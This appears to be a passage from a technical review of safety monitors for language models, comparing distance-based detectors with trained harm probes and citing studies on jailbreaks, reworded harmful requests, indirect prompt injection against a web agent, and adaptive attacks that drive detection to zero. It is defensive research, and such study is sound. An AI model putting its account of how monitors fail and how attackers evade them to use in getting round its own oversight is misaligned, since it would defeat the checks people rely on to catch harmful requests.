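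Suppose that harmful requests differ from ordinary ones along only one direction, where their average is four standard deviations higher. This raises the average d² by 4² = 16, which is small compared with its random variation of 45. The distance-based detector flags about 10% of the harmful requests, compared with about 5% of ordinary ones.

A detector given the direction can leave out the other 999 directions. It uses one number with a standard deviation of 1, so a threshold of 1.645 gives the same 5% false-alarm rate. Harmful inputs average 4, which is 2.355 above that threshold, so the detection rate is Φ(2.355), or about 99%.

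The table gives the detection rate for the same shift with different numbers of features. The last row has as many features as one layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Features | Threshold for d² at 5% false alarms | Detection by distance | Detection along the known direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.84 | 98% | 99% |
| 10 | 18.3 | 79% | 99% |
| 100 | 124 | 29% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 1,075 | 10% | 99% |
| 4,096 | 4,246 | 7% | 99% |

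With 1,000 features, harmful requests have to shift about 8.7 standard deviations along one direction before a distance-based detector catches half of them. The necessary shift grows roughly with the fourth root of the number of features, so it doubles when there are 16 times as many features.

With 1,000 features, ordinary points lie in a thin shell around the mean instead of crowding close to it as they do in two dimensions. Their average distance from the mean is 31.6, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. Harmful requests with a shift of four lie at about 31.9, well within the range for ordinary points. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, found such a shell in real text. They computed embeddings, which are feature vectors from a text encoder, for 10,000 ordinary instructions. The distances from the mean closely followed the distribution predicted for 1,024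 independent normal features.

An input near the decision boundary is even harder to catch. Suppose someone words a harmful request so that its value along the harm direction is just under 1.645, while its other features remain ordinary. The test that uses this direction does not flag it. That value contributes 2.7 to d², compared with an average of 1 for an ordinary request, so the distance-based detector flags it about 5.4% of the time, only slightly more often than it flags an ordinary request. Running both detectors together would therefore add little.

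Nearest-neighbour distances also combine differences across every feature. In this example, the squared distance between two ordinary requests averages 2,000 with a standard deviation of about 89, and a shift of four adds only 16.

### The assumptions behind the example

Independence matters little here because Σ⁻¹ in effect rotates and rescales correlated features into uncorrelated ones with a variance of 1, and jointly normal features that are uncorrelated are also independent. After this transformation, the size of a shift depends on how much ordinary requests vary in its direction. If they vary very little, a small change in the activations can be far more than four standard deviations, and the Mahalanobis detector will detect it when a detector based on Euclidean distance would not.

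The assumption of normal distributions matters more. Some ordinary requests may have large values in many features at once, perhaps because they are unusually long or in another language. d² then varies more than in the example, which makes a shift along one direction even harder to detect.

The example also assumes that the second detector has the exact harm direction, but a rough estimate is enough to outperform the distance-based detector. With an estimate that is 60° off, the second detector measures half of the shift and still catches 64% of the harmful requests. The distance-based detector does better only once the estimate is about 85° off.

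A distance-based detector does better than the probe on a kind of harm that the probe's training data did not cover. The probe flags only 5% of requests shifted at right angles to its direction, however large the shift. The distance-based detector flags about 97% of them when the shift is 13 standard deviations.

Distance also works well when a difference is spread over many features. If all 1,000 features shift by half a standard deviation, the average d² rises by 250, and the detector catches more than 99% of the shifted inputs even though no single feature looks odd. Whether distance-based detection can work therefore depends on whether harmful requests differ from ordinary ones a little in many directions or noticeably in only a few.

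### The argument that harmful text is atypical

Ganguly and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that adversarial prompts must depart from the regularities of natural language to exploit a model's weaknesses, so a good model of safe text will expose them. In a first test with 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.944, compared with 0.733 for plain distance.

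The full detector, T3, passes each text through three encoders. For each encoder, it computes four measures of how the text's embedding relates to its neighbours among known safe texts. It then checks whether the resulting 12 numbers are typical of safe text. With its threshold set to catch 95% of harmful texts, T3 had a false-alarm rate of 2.0% on the OffensEval benchmark and 3.5% on the Davidson benchmark. The best competing detectors had rates of 75.2% and 61.7%.

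These impressive results may reflect the sources of the texts more than harm. The safe texts came from collections of instructions for chatbots, while OffensEval and Davidson consist of tweets. Tweets differ from instructions in length, spelling, vocabulary and purpose, and distance easily detects such widespread differences. A detector that merely recognised tweets would score just as well. Testing the claim about harm requires harmless texts of the same kind as the harmful ones. Ganguly and colleagues partly address this with OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that sound harmful, on which T3 made 75% fewer wrong refusals than traditional methods.

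Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, fitted a detector to 200 ordinary instructions and no harmful ones. The detector found the direction in which the instructions' activations varied most and flagged prompts whose angle to that direction was unusual. Its AUROC was at least 0.937 on six small Qwen models, and the harmful prompts had nearly identical angles. He suspected that the narrow template of the AdvBench prompts was responsible.

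In his later study of 12 models, Llorente-Saguer removed the final full stops that distinguished those prompts. A similar angle score then had an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.77 on the same two Qwen families. The full stop probably explains much of the earlier success, since the first detector used only the activations of the last token. But he also pooled the tokens differently and added harder test prompts, which may account for some of the drop.

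Extra directions weakened the signal even in the earlier result. When the detector used the angles to two, three or four directions instead of one, the best of these versions had an AUROC 0.033 to 0.063 lower than the original, depending on the model.

### Detection rates without labels

In the later study, the optimised harm probe caught about 80% of harmful requests at a 1% false-alarm rate. Three scores that needed no harmful examples each caught less than 5% at that rate on every model: the position along the main direction of harmless variation, the angle from the harmless average, and perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the text. On one of the Gemma models, a direction chosen at random caught 7.8%, more than any of the three.

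These measurements show that the main ways harmless requests vary have little to do with harm. The harm direction was on average 82° from the main direction of harmless variation, so moving a request along one direction moves it only about 14% as far along the other. None of the measurements is a Mahalanobis score, so they do not test the worked example directly.

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, tested a detector that does use the Mahalanobis distance. It measures how a request's activations change from each layer to the next. For each layer, it standardises every number using 200 clean examples, then adds up the squares to get a distance that ignores correlations. It then computes a second Mahalanobis distance from the 28 to 48 layer distances, this time accounting for correlations. They aimed for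 a false-alarm rate of 10%.

The detector flagged between 27% (on Llama-3-8B) and 92% (on Qwen2.5-14B) of 100 plainly worded harmful requests. This kind of detector can therefore work well on some models, but its detection rate on Llama was less than three times the intended false-alarm rate. When harmful requests were placed inside elaborate role-play templates, the detector flagged 92% to 100% of them on all four models. Such a template makes the whole prompt look unlike an ordinary instruction, whereas a plain harmful request may differ only in what it asks for.

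Min and colleagues also compared their detector with one trained on labelled attacks. Across the jailbreak tests, the trained detector's average AUROC was higher by 0.16 on Llama-3-8B but by only 0.03 on Qwen2.5-14B. The performance lost by doing without labels therefore varies greatly between models, and a developer would have to measure it for each one.

### A trained probe and a distance on the same features

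Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, compared the two approaches on a computer-use agent, an AI model that uses screenshots and text to operate websites. They studied indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read. They took recordings of 80 web tasks and planted text at one step of each, in a visible banner on the screenshot, in the text description of the page, or in the output of a tool.

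They trained a linear probe for each of the three places and tested each one on 20 tasks, with about 20 injected steps and 200 clean ones. They also fitted six Mahalanobis detectors to clean steps only. One used all 107,520 features, and the other five each used the activations from a different group of tokens. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Place of the planted text | Trained probe | Mahalanobis, all features | Mahalanobis, five token groups |
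|---|---|---|---|
| Banner on the screenshot | 0.998 | 0.546 | 0.43 to 0.52 |
| Description of the page | 0.705 | 0.539 | 0.47 to 0.58 |
| Tool output | 0.771 | 0.740 | 0.45 to 0.79 |

Li and colleagues do not specify whether the all-features column concerns malicious text or the harmless text they planted for comparison. The token-group column concerns malicious text and shows the same result for the banner, which the probe found almost perfectly while distance did no better than guessing. For tool output, the best distance score matched the probe.

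Poor covariance estimates may explain part of the gap. The recordings contain only 726 clean steps, and Li and colleagues reserved some of those for testing, which left far too few to learn how 107,520 features vary together. Shrinkage makes the calculation possible but cannot supply the missing information. The probe's results for the page description and tool output are also uncertain because there were only 20 injected test steps. Their 95% confidence intervals are 0.60 to 0.82 and 0.63 to 0.90, respectively.

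#### Checking what the probe detects

An AUROC of 0.998 does not mean that the probe recognises malicious instructions. The most revealing check that Li and colleagues propose replaces the malicious banner with a control banner of the same size, colour and position on the same screenshot. A banner of scrambled characters was as easy to distinguish from clean steps as the malicious one, with the same AUROC of 0.998. The AUROC for distinguishing the two banners from each other was 0.489.

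The probe distinguished banners containing a harmless instruction, such as a tip about using the page, from clean steps with an AUROC of 0.993. For an empty coloured rectangle, the AUROC was only 0.691. The probe therefore seems to respond mainly to banners full of text, although it also ranked malicious instructions above harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.718.

Another check uses a classifier that has no access to the activations. For text planted in page descriptions and tool output, this classifier reached an AUROC of 1.000 using four simple numbers. One of them was the difference in prompt length between a step and its clean version, which is zero for every clean step and positive for every injected one. Given malicious and harmless text of roughly the same length, the probes ranked the harmless text higher more than half the time.

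These checks show that the Mahalanobis detector failed to flag a bright yellow banner full of text, not a subtle sign of malice. A change can therefore be obvious to a person, and easy for a trained probe to find, without making the features unusual overall. A harmful request that differs from a legitimate one only in the action it asks for may change the features even less.

### Altered images and an adaptive attacker

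*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) tests an attack on images that takes a distance-based detector into account. The attack altered pictures so heavily that people could barely recognise them, while the network kept its original, correct label. In a pilot with five participants, people identified only about 8% of the most heavily altered images. The network's confidence remained close to 100%, which means these images are far from the decision boundary, so the experiment tests the detectors but doesn't cover the near-boundary case.

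Borji set each detector's threshold to give a false-alarm rate of about 5% on ordinary images. In tests with ResNet-18, a standard network, and small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, the confidence and energy detectors flagged 0% of the altered images. Both use only the network's output, which looked entirely normal. A nearest-neighbour detector using cosine similarity also flagged 0%, because the altered images' feature vectors pointed in much the same direction as those of ordinary images.

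The Mahalanobis detector flagged 100%, and it flagged 98% of conventional adversarial images, whose alterations are too small to notice. The confidence detector flagged none of the conventional adversarial images. Mahalanobis distance can therefore reveal changes that are not apparent from a network's output, provided the attacker is unaware of the detector.

Once the attacker took the detector into account, the detection rate fell from 100% to 0%. The network still gave the original label to at least 99% of the images, and the alterations were as large as before. The rate also fell to 0% for a second Mahalanobis detector, which Borji had fitted to different images, so keeping the fitted values secret would not have protected the first detector. The original alterations had made the features unusual, but the network's label did not depend on the features being unusual.

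The initial success also depended on the network. On a vision transformer, a different type of image model, the Mahalanobis detector caught at most 50% of the altered images, even when the attacker did not know it was in use.

These results may not carry over fully to text. An attacker can adjust every pixel of an image by a tiny amount, but can change a request only by replacing whole words or characters, which gives less control over the request's features. Borji also tested only particular detectors, a gap that a theorem on robust detection partly fills.

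One version of the detector used a separate covariance matrix for each class of image. When Borji set its threshold on the same images he had used to fit it, the detector flagged 100% of the adaptive attacker's altered images, but it also flagged 77% of new ordinary images. When he set the threshold on separate images, it flagged 0% of the altered images.

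## How the signals that detectors read become weaker

A harm probe can outperform a distance-based detector because training gives it a direction to measure. That direction combines everything that distinguished the harmful training examples from the harmless ones. In most training sets, harmful requests are worded differently from harmless ones, the model represents their content as harmful, and it is about to refuse them. All three signals can raise the probe's score, and a request can lose any of them while keeping the same aim.

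In the earlier two-curve model, a threshold of 2.33 gives a 1% false-alarm rate. This example assumes that plainly worded harmful requests score 4 on average: two points from wording, one from the language model's internal representation of harm, and one from its representation of refusal.

| Signals present | Average score | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wording, sense of harm, plan to refuse | 4 | 95% |
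| Sense of harm, plan to refuse | 2 | 37% |
| Sense of harm | 1 | 9% |
| None | 0 | 1% |

Harmful requests that have lost only the wording signal score 2 on average, slightly below the threshold, so many of them fall just on the harmless side of the decision boundary even though their purpose has not changed. The detection rate on a benchmark of plainly worded requests would be 95% however the four points were divided, so a developer could not find this problem from the benchmark.

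### Surface wording

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, investigated how much probes depend on wording. They trained classifiers on the last token's activations in the final layer of seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. When the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, accuracy was above 98%.

The probes were then trained on ordinary instructions from Alpaca and one of two harmful datasets, and tested on datasets they had not seen. The detection rate on the harmful prompts of HarmBench and AdvBench fell to between 0% and 43%, depending on the model and the training set. The false-alarm rate on Dolly, a set of harmless prompts, was 5% to 21%. One probe on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model flagged none of the HarmBench prompts but 10% of the harmless ones.

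A likely reason is that the two harmful training sets consist largely of questions, while Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench consist largely of instructions. A probe could do well in training by distinguishing questions from instructions, but it would then classify harmful instructions as harmless. Llorente-Saguer's probes, trained on harmful and harmless instructions, performed much better on unseen collections. How severe the collapse is therefore depends on how the training sets differ.

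Wang and colleagues also trained naive Bayes classifiers, which use only counts of words and short word sequences. These classifiers were 84% to 100% accurate, and mostly above 95%, on test prompts from the same datasets as the training prompts. High accuracy on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a probe has learned anything beyond vocabulary and phrasing.

Another experiment separated the phrasing from the content. A language model replaced the harmful part of each prompt with something innocent while keeping its grammar and length, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these innocent prompts. When the language model rephrased the innocent prompts to remove the original sentence pattern, the probes passed 83% to 100% of them.

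Individual words mattered too. On the harmless half of XSTest, the false-alarm rate was 40% to 80%.

Wang and colleagues conclude that probes learn superficial patterns instead of harmfulness. Their results support this for probes trained on mismatched datasets, but do not rule out a better signal of harmfulness in the activations. A probe can reduce its training error by using a sentence pattern if every training prompt with that pattern is harmful. Schwarz trained classifiers on matched pairs, where the pattern did not help with classification, and these classifiers separated new pairs well.

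#### The same aim in different words

Whoever writes a request controls any signal that comes from its wording. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) measured how much this matters. It used 647 harmful requests from three benchmarks, each in three versions that asked for the same thing in different words. Two language models checked that the aim had not changed, and two human annotators confirmed this on a sample.

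Karne scored every version with seven detectors, with each threshold set to give a 1% false-alarm rate on 10,000 ordinary conversations. A linear probe on Gemma-4-31B's activations flagged 43% of the requests in one wording and 94% in another. For four safety classifiers that use only the text, the share flagged differed between wordings by 17 to 79 percentage points. The linear probe's AUROC was at least 0.91 in every wording.

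To test whether wording causes the change in verdict, Karne computed the average difference in activations between two wordings of the same requests in one of the text classifiers, Qwen3Guard. Adding this difference to the activations of other requests, with their text unchanged, raised the share flagged from 26% to 100%. A random change of the same size had no effect. A difference computed from harmless requests alone still raised the share to 96%, so the classifier was responding to something that harmful and harmless requests have in common.

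This is strong evidence, but about only one classifier. Karne did not repeat the experiment on a harm probe. Language models wrote the alternative versions, so these may differ from what real users would write.

### The model's sense of harm

A probe would be more reliable if its score followed the model's internal representation of how harmful a request's content is. Researchers usually measure this representation by how far the activations lie along a direction that separates harmful from harmless content.

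#### Lower readings under successful jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an adversarial input that gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) examined whether jailbreaks make chat models represent harmful requests as less harmful. They tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 352 harmful requests and 25 types of jailbreak, and selected the types that worked on each model.

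To find a harm direction, they had a chatbot rewrite each harmful request as a harmless one that kept the sentence structure and most of the words. They averaged the activations at the token that ends the user's instruction, then subtracted the average for the harmless versions from the average for the harmful ones. This comparison removes much of the difference in phrasing that misled the probes of Wang and colleagues. They then measured the cosine similarity between this direction and the activations of requests that had jailbroken the model.

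In most of the models, the similarity was substantially lower with a jailbreak than without one for the same kind of request. The drop was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B. The published version, *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026), still concludes that effective jailbreaks noticeably reduce the model's perception of harm.

However, the jailbreak types that lowered the reading most were not the most successful, and one type succeeded on 97% of requests to a Qwen model while lowering the reading only modestly. The evidence is also correlational, as Ball and colleagues point out. A jailbreak may lower the reading through one effect and prevent the refusal through another.

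The direction may also partly encode the decision to refuse. Other researchers had found that activations at the end of an instruction encode this decision, and adding the direction to harmless questions made the models refuse them. Ball and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a direction averaged over all the request's tokens. They found a similar pattern, but the drops were smaller in every model except MPT 7B.

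#### The drop relative to the threshold

Karne's measurements show how large such a drop can be. Gemma-4-31B refused 344 of the requests in one wording but answered them in another. The average reading was 3.8 standard deviations lower in the wording that the model answered, measured in standard deviations of the reading across ordinary harmless requests. This drop is larger than the distance from the average harmless request to a threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate, which is 2.1 standard deviations.

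The requests that the model answered had higher readings than typical harmless ones. They averaged 1.2 to 1.5, while only about 10% of harmless requests exceed 1.1. But even with a threshold that allows 10% false alarms, a detector would miss half of the answered requests in the wording that the model answered most often.

#### Refusal can fail while the sense of harm remains

Some jailbreaks leave a model's internal representation of harm largely intact. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) compared harmful requests with harmless ones of the same topic and form, with and without a jailbreak. When a jailbreak succeeded, the difference between the model's internal representations of the two groups remained strong at the tokens of the request but weakened where the reply begins. Reversing selected internal changes at the start of the reply restored refusal,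 which is causal evidence that those changes contributed to the jailbreak's success.

*HARC* (2026) likewise treats harmfulness and refusal as separable signals. Some attacks suppress one of them before the reply begins, and others suppress both. An attack can therefore produce a harmful answer without weakening the harmfulness signal. A detector that measures harmfulness might still catch a request that suppresses only refusal, if it reads that signal from the request itself.

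#### A study of more than 30,000 prompts

In *Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (2025), Gao, Geng and colleagues attribute some disagreements in this field to small samples, since earlier studies often used about 100 prompts of each type. For their own study, they collected 32,507 harmless, harmful and jailbreak prompts and mapped the prompts' activations in Vicuna-7B into two dimensions.

With 60 prompts of each type, the jailbreaks appeared to lie among the harmless prompts, as one figure caption suggests when it describes jailbreaks as moving harmful activations "into the benign space". But with 500 of each, the jailbreaks lay apart from both the harmless and the harmful prompts, which might let a detector catch some of them.

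Gao and colleagues propose that the harmful requests a model recognises occupy a closed region of its activation space, and that a jailbreak succeeds by moving a request out of that region in almost any direction. To test this, they moved the activations of harmful requests in random directions. Without this movement, the model resisted more than 99% of the requests. The share fell as the distance grew, dropping sharply between distances of 10 and 20 in the first layer. It took larger movements to lower the share in deeper layers.

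A random direction is almost at right angles to any harm direction. In Vicuna-7B, which has 4,096 features, a random movement of 20 typically changes an input's position along a given direction by only about 0.3. The score of a linear probe at that layer would hardly change, so the experiment suggests that the model can stop refusing while the probe's score stays almost the same. However, later layers could amplify the change.

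Random movements may also simply disrupt the model. Ball and colleagues found that adding a random vector sometimes produced truncated or irrelevant answers. The closed region that Gao and colleagues describe is more a plausible hypothesis than an established finding, because they studied a single model from 2023 and two-dimensional maps can hide differences in thousands of dimensions.

### The plan to refuse

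By the time a chat model produces its first word, its activations must already determine whether the reply starts like an answer or a refusal. A probe trained on harmful and harmless requests can learn to detect whether the model is about to refuse, even if its designers didn't intend this, because models refuse most of the harmful requests and few of the harmless ones.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues argue in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) that researchers have often mistaken a refusal direction for a harm direction. They support this claim by changing a model's activations along each direction. Changes along the harm direction led the model to treat harmless instructions as harmful, while changes along the refusal direction tended to make it refuse without changing its judgment of the request.

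*JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a probe trained to detect harmful requests can easily pick up whether the model is about to comply or refuse. The researchers trained probes on harmful requests and harmless counterparts in five models with up to 13 billion parameters. In Llama-2-7B, the probes were about 99% accurate from the middle layers onward. The researchers then identified the words that each probe's direction made most likely. For two of the three kinds of probe, the "safe" end of the direction produced words such as "Sure", and the "harmful" end produced words such as "Sorry" and "cannot".

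He and colleagues also identified a few components that push the model toward refusing or agreeing. On jailbreak prompts, they compared the change in those components with the probability of "safe" given by a probe. The correlation ranged from 0.64 to 0.79 across the five models, so the components account for roughly 41% to 62% of the variation in the probe's probability. Part of this correlation comes from the method, because the researchers used the probe's direction to choose the words they used to measure the components.

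#### Separating judgment from plan

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, give the most direct test of what a score follows. They write the score of a request x as

s(x) = a·J(x) + b·P(x) + ε

where J(x) is a judgment of how harmful the request is, P(x) is the model's tendency to refuse it, and ε is everything else. The weights a and b determine how much each part matters. Mishra and colleagues call a score faithful if the judgment dominates.

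Nobody can calculate a and b directly, because the judgment and the plan both depend on the same request. Mishra and colleagues instead used disagreements between models about what to refuse. They studied 15 open models from four developers, and every pair disagreed on at least 115 prompts.

The test uses prompts that exactly one of two models, A and B, refused. On these prompts, A's score might rank a prompt A refused above one A answered 70% of the time. If B's score is an identical judgment of the text, it ranks a prompt B refused above one B answered only 30% of the time, because B refused exactly the prompts that A answered. The two figures then add up to 1. If each score instead reflects its own model's plan to refuse or answer, both figures can exceed 50%. The test statistic is therefore their sum minus 1, which is 0 for a shared judgment and positive when each score follows its own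 model's decisions.

#### Two places to take the reading

A chat model receives each request inside a template, a fixed set of tokens that marks where the user's message ends and the reply begins. Mishra and colleagues measured the model's activations at two positions. The first is the last token of the request, the earliest point where the activations can reflect the whole request. The second is the last template token before the reply, where the activations determine the reply's first word.

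They applied Latent Guard at both positions. It compares a request's activations with the averages for harmful and harmless examples. On 1,048 prompts, the disagreement statistic was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply. The same statistic was 0.45 for the probability that the model's first word would begin a refusal. The earlier reading therefore mostly reflects a judgment the models share, while the later one depends much more on each model's own decision.

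#### Detection on reworded prompts

Mishra and colleagues then tested detection on 2,248 reworded prompts whose wording suggested the wrong label. On ordinary test data, every activation-based method had an AUROC of at least 0.998. On the reworded prompts, Latent Guard's median AUROC at the end of the request was 0.62. A classifier that weighed only words and word pairs did better, with 0.75, but it had far more training examples.

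The models refused about 4.5% of the harmless reworded prompts and 32% of the harmful ones. For a fair comparison, the researchers set each detector's threshold so that it flagged the same number of harmless prompts as the model had refused. The table gives the median share of harmful prompts caught at that false-alarm rate.

| Detector | Source of the reading | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
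| The model's own refusals | reply | 32% |
| Latent Guard | end of the request | 23% |
| Linear probe, 2,000 examples per class | end of the request | 31% |
| Linear classifier on sentence embeddings, same examples | text only | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3 | text only | 40% |
| Latent Guard | just before the reply | 44% |

The two Latent Guard rows use the same 200 training examples, so the only difference is where the detector takes its reading. The later reading was clearly better than the model's refusals in 12 of the 15 models and clearly worse in none. The difference between 44% and 32% overstates the typical gain, because both figures are medians. Comparing the detector with the refusals within each model gives a median gain of about 7 percentage points.

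Some of that gain comes from flagging prompts for which the model had already avoided most of the harm. Mishra and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. An audit of 135 replies to harmful prompts that this rule had counted as answers found that only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial answers, sanitised answers or refusals that didn't use the listed phrases.

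#### Failing together

A developer adds a detector mainly to catch harmful requests that the model would answer. If the detector's score follows the model's plan to refuse, the score is high mostly when the model is about to refuse anyway, so an alarm adds little. When a rewording lowers the chance of refusal, P(x) falls, and the score falls by b times as much. The detector can then miss a harmful request for the same reason that the model answers it. It also flags harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses.

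The later Latent Guard reading flagged 94% of the harmful prompts that the model refused but only 18% of those it answered. The model refused 32% of harmful prompts, so the two safeguards together stopped about 44%. A detector that caught 44% of harmful prompts independently of the model's refusals would have raised the combined figure to about 62%.

If the later reading were a judgment of harm, training on more examples labelled by harm should improve it, but detection got worse. With 100 examples per class, a linear probe at that position caught 8 percentage points more than the model's refusals did. With 2,000 per class, it caught 2.5 points fewer than the refusals did, and its scores followed the model's decisions less closely. The additional labels had moved the probe away from the plan.

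The same pattern held across all 38 combinations of method, training set and position. Combinations with a disagreement statistic of 0.18 or less on the reworded prompts had a median gain of at most 3 points over the model's refusals, while those with 0.25 or more gained 4 to 10 points. No combination had a statistic between 0.18 and 0.25.

Faithful probes trained on at least 500 examples per class did catch far more than the model's refusals in one case, when the harmless test prompts were all ordinary instructions containing alarming words. With 2,000 examples, the gain was 47 to 57 points. But at the threshold chosen for those prompts, a linear probe at the end of the request also flagged 59% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, compared with 4% for the model's refusals.

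Mishra and colleagues tested only simple detectors at two positions, in open models with up to 32 billion parameters. A detector that combines many positions might find a judgment that theirs missed.

Moving the detector outside the model does not entirely remove the problem. Llama Guard 3 has no access to the model's plan, yet it flagged only 19% of the harmful prompts that the model answered, about the same share as the later Latent Guard reading. In Karne's study, all seven detectors caught a larger share of the requests that the model refused than of those it answered. In the wording that the model answered most often, the share was 1.1 to 6.4 times as large. This suggests that if a model and a detector respond to the same wording, they can fail together even when neither has access to the other.

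### Harm along another direction

Some requests never had the signal that a probe measures. *When Words Are Safe but Actions Kill* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies instructions for household robots. It uses the term "textual risk" for instructions whose wording is openly dangerous, such as setting fire to a curtain, and "physical risk" for those that use harmless words but are dangerous to carry out, such as microwaving an egg.

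The study used 300 safe tasks, 113 tasks with textual risks, and 187 tasks with physical risks. In each of four Qwen2.5 models, it trained one linear probe to separate the textual risks from the safe tasks and another to separate the physical risks from the same safe tasks. The angle between the two probes' directions was 72° to 76°.

At such angles, a shift along one direction moves an input only 24% to 32% as far along the other. If physical risks lie four standard deviations from safe tasks along their own direction, and the features vary equally in all directions, the textual probe's score rises by only about 1 to 1.3 standard deviations. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the probe then catches roughly 9% to 14% of the physical risks.

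In the experiment, the textual probe caught 87% to 91% of the textual risks but only 20% to 33% of the physical ones. A probe trained on both kinds of risk caught 79% to 82% of the physical ones. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the textual probe raised no false alarms while the combined probe flagged 12% to 14% of safe tasks. The textual probe would have caught more risks with a lower threshold.

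Two probes trained on small samples can differ by chance, so the angle also has to be compared with a baseline. For the smallest model, the researchers repeatedly split the dangerous tasks at random into groups of the same sizes as the real ones and trained a probe on each group. The 200 random splits gave an average angle of 60°, and none reached the 76° of the real split. The separation in that model is therefore real, but much smaller than it looks from the raw angle. The researchers did not complete this check for the three larger models.

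Wording could still explain part of the result, because a list of 25 keywords determined which tasks counted as textual risks. A classifier that used only words caught 70% of the physical risks. The researchers therefore built 10,000 more instructions in which the danger depended on the combination of an object and a place, and neither alone was enough to predict it. The word-based classifier had an AUROC of 0.497, no better than guessing. A probe on the smallest model's activations reached 0.718 on combinations it had not seen in training, compared with 0.398 for a control probe trained on labels unrelated to physical danger.

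## When closeness to the boundary gives an input away

A harmful request that loses some of the signals a probe uses can end up just on the harmless side of the decision boundary. Some researchers treat such a small margin as a warning sign, which makes sense if ordinary inputs seldom fall so close to the boundary. The idea worked well on images, but the evidence from language models is mixed and depends heavily on which harmless requests the researchers used for comparison.

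### Why a small margin might be a warning

The argument that closeness to the boundary gives an input away rests on two claims. First, training pushes the classes apart, so few ordinary inputs remain near the boundary, and an input found there probably has an unusual origin. Second, a slight change to such an input reverses the classifier's decision, which a detector can check without knowing how the input was made.

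Input sensitivity is one measure of this instability. It is the steepness with which a classifier's loss changes as the input changes, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives its own verdict. For the logistic probe in the two-feature example, the sensitivity to the features is

sensitivity = (1 − p) ‖w‖

where p is the probability of the verdict. Far from the boundary, p is almost 1, so 1 − p is almost zero and the loss is nearly flat. At the boundary, p is one half and the sensitivity reaches its maximum of ‖w‖/2, which is 2.5 in the example. The last column of the table shows how often the verdict flips when random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 changes each feature.

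| Request | By the policy | Margin | Sensitivity | Verdict flips under noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | harmful | 2.8 | 0.000004 | 0% |
| B | harmless | 2 | 0.0002 | 0% |
| C | harmful | 0.08 | 2.0 | 21% |
| D | harmless | 0.06 | 2.1 | 27% |

Request C stands out clearly from A and B, but the borderline request D stands out slightly more. Both measures depend only on the margin in this example, so they can't be used to tell whether C or D is the harmful one.

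A margin alarm on a single linear probe adds no information, because flagging every request on the harmless side with a margin below 0.1 is the same as lowering the threshold from 0 to −0.5. The alarm can add information if it uses a different classifier from the one that gives the verdict. It can also add information if it measures sensitivity at the input instead of at the features, because sensitivity at the input also depends on how strongly the features respond to the input. In either case, the alarm's usefulness depends on how many ordinary inputs lie near the boundary.

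### Image classifiers

Li, Wang and Wu (*Are L2 adversarial examples intrinsically different?*, 2020) trained a detector on the sensitivity of image classifiers to each pixel. They expected it to work against attacks that minimize the total change to a picture, because such attacks tend to stop just beyond the boundary. Other attacks limit only how much each pixel may change, and often move the picture well past the boundary.

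The table gives the AUROCs for two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and a 20-class subset of ImageNet. It includes a detector that uses raw pixels and a Mahalanobis detector for comparison. The attackers did not know about the detectors.

| Pictures | What the attack limits | Sensitivity | Pixels | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | total change | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.93 to 0.94 |
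| CIFAR-10 | change per pixel | 0.64 to 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.71 to 0.83 |
| ImageNet subset | total change | 0.98 to 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.90 to 0.94 |
| ImageNet subset | change per pixel | 0.71 to 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.75 to 0.80 |

Sensitivity was the best signal for altered pictures close to the boundary, where the pixel detector did no better than guessing. Sensitivity was less reliable for pictures farther away, but their larger changes were easy to detect in the pixels. Li and colleagues therefore combined the two detectors, using whichever was more confident about each picture, and reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every test.

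They then tested attackers who knew about the defence, with eight attacks on each of three datasets. Against the sensitivity detector alone, the attackers succeeded more than half the time in 10 of the 24 tests. Against the combined detector, the attackers did so in only two tests, but succeeded more than a quarter of the time in 13. In one of the two worst cases, they had to change the pictures about 13 times as much as without the detector, and the noise was easy to see. In the other, they needed only 37% more change. A small margin, which had been a strong clue to an attack, was therefore much weaker evidence once attackers had a reason to avoid it.

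Yousefzadeh (2022), in *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space*, measured how rare ordinary pictures are near the boundary. He used the 64 features in the last hidden layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10. The step from these features to a label is linear, so he could calculate each picture's margin exactly. He compared the margin with the picture's distance to the convex hull of the training pictures, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all.

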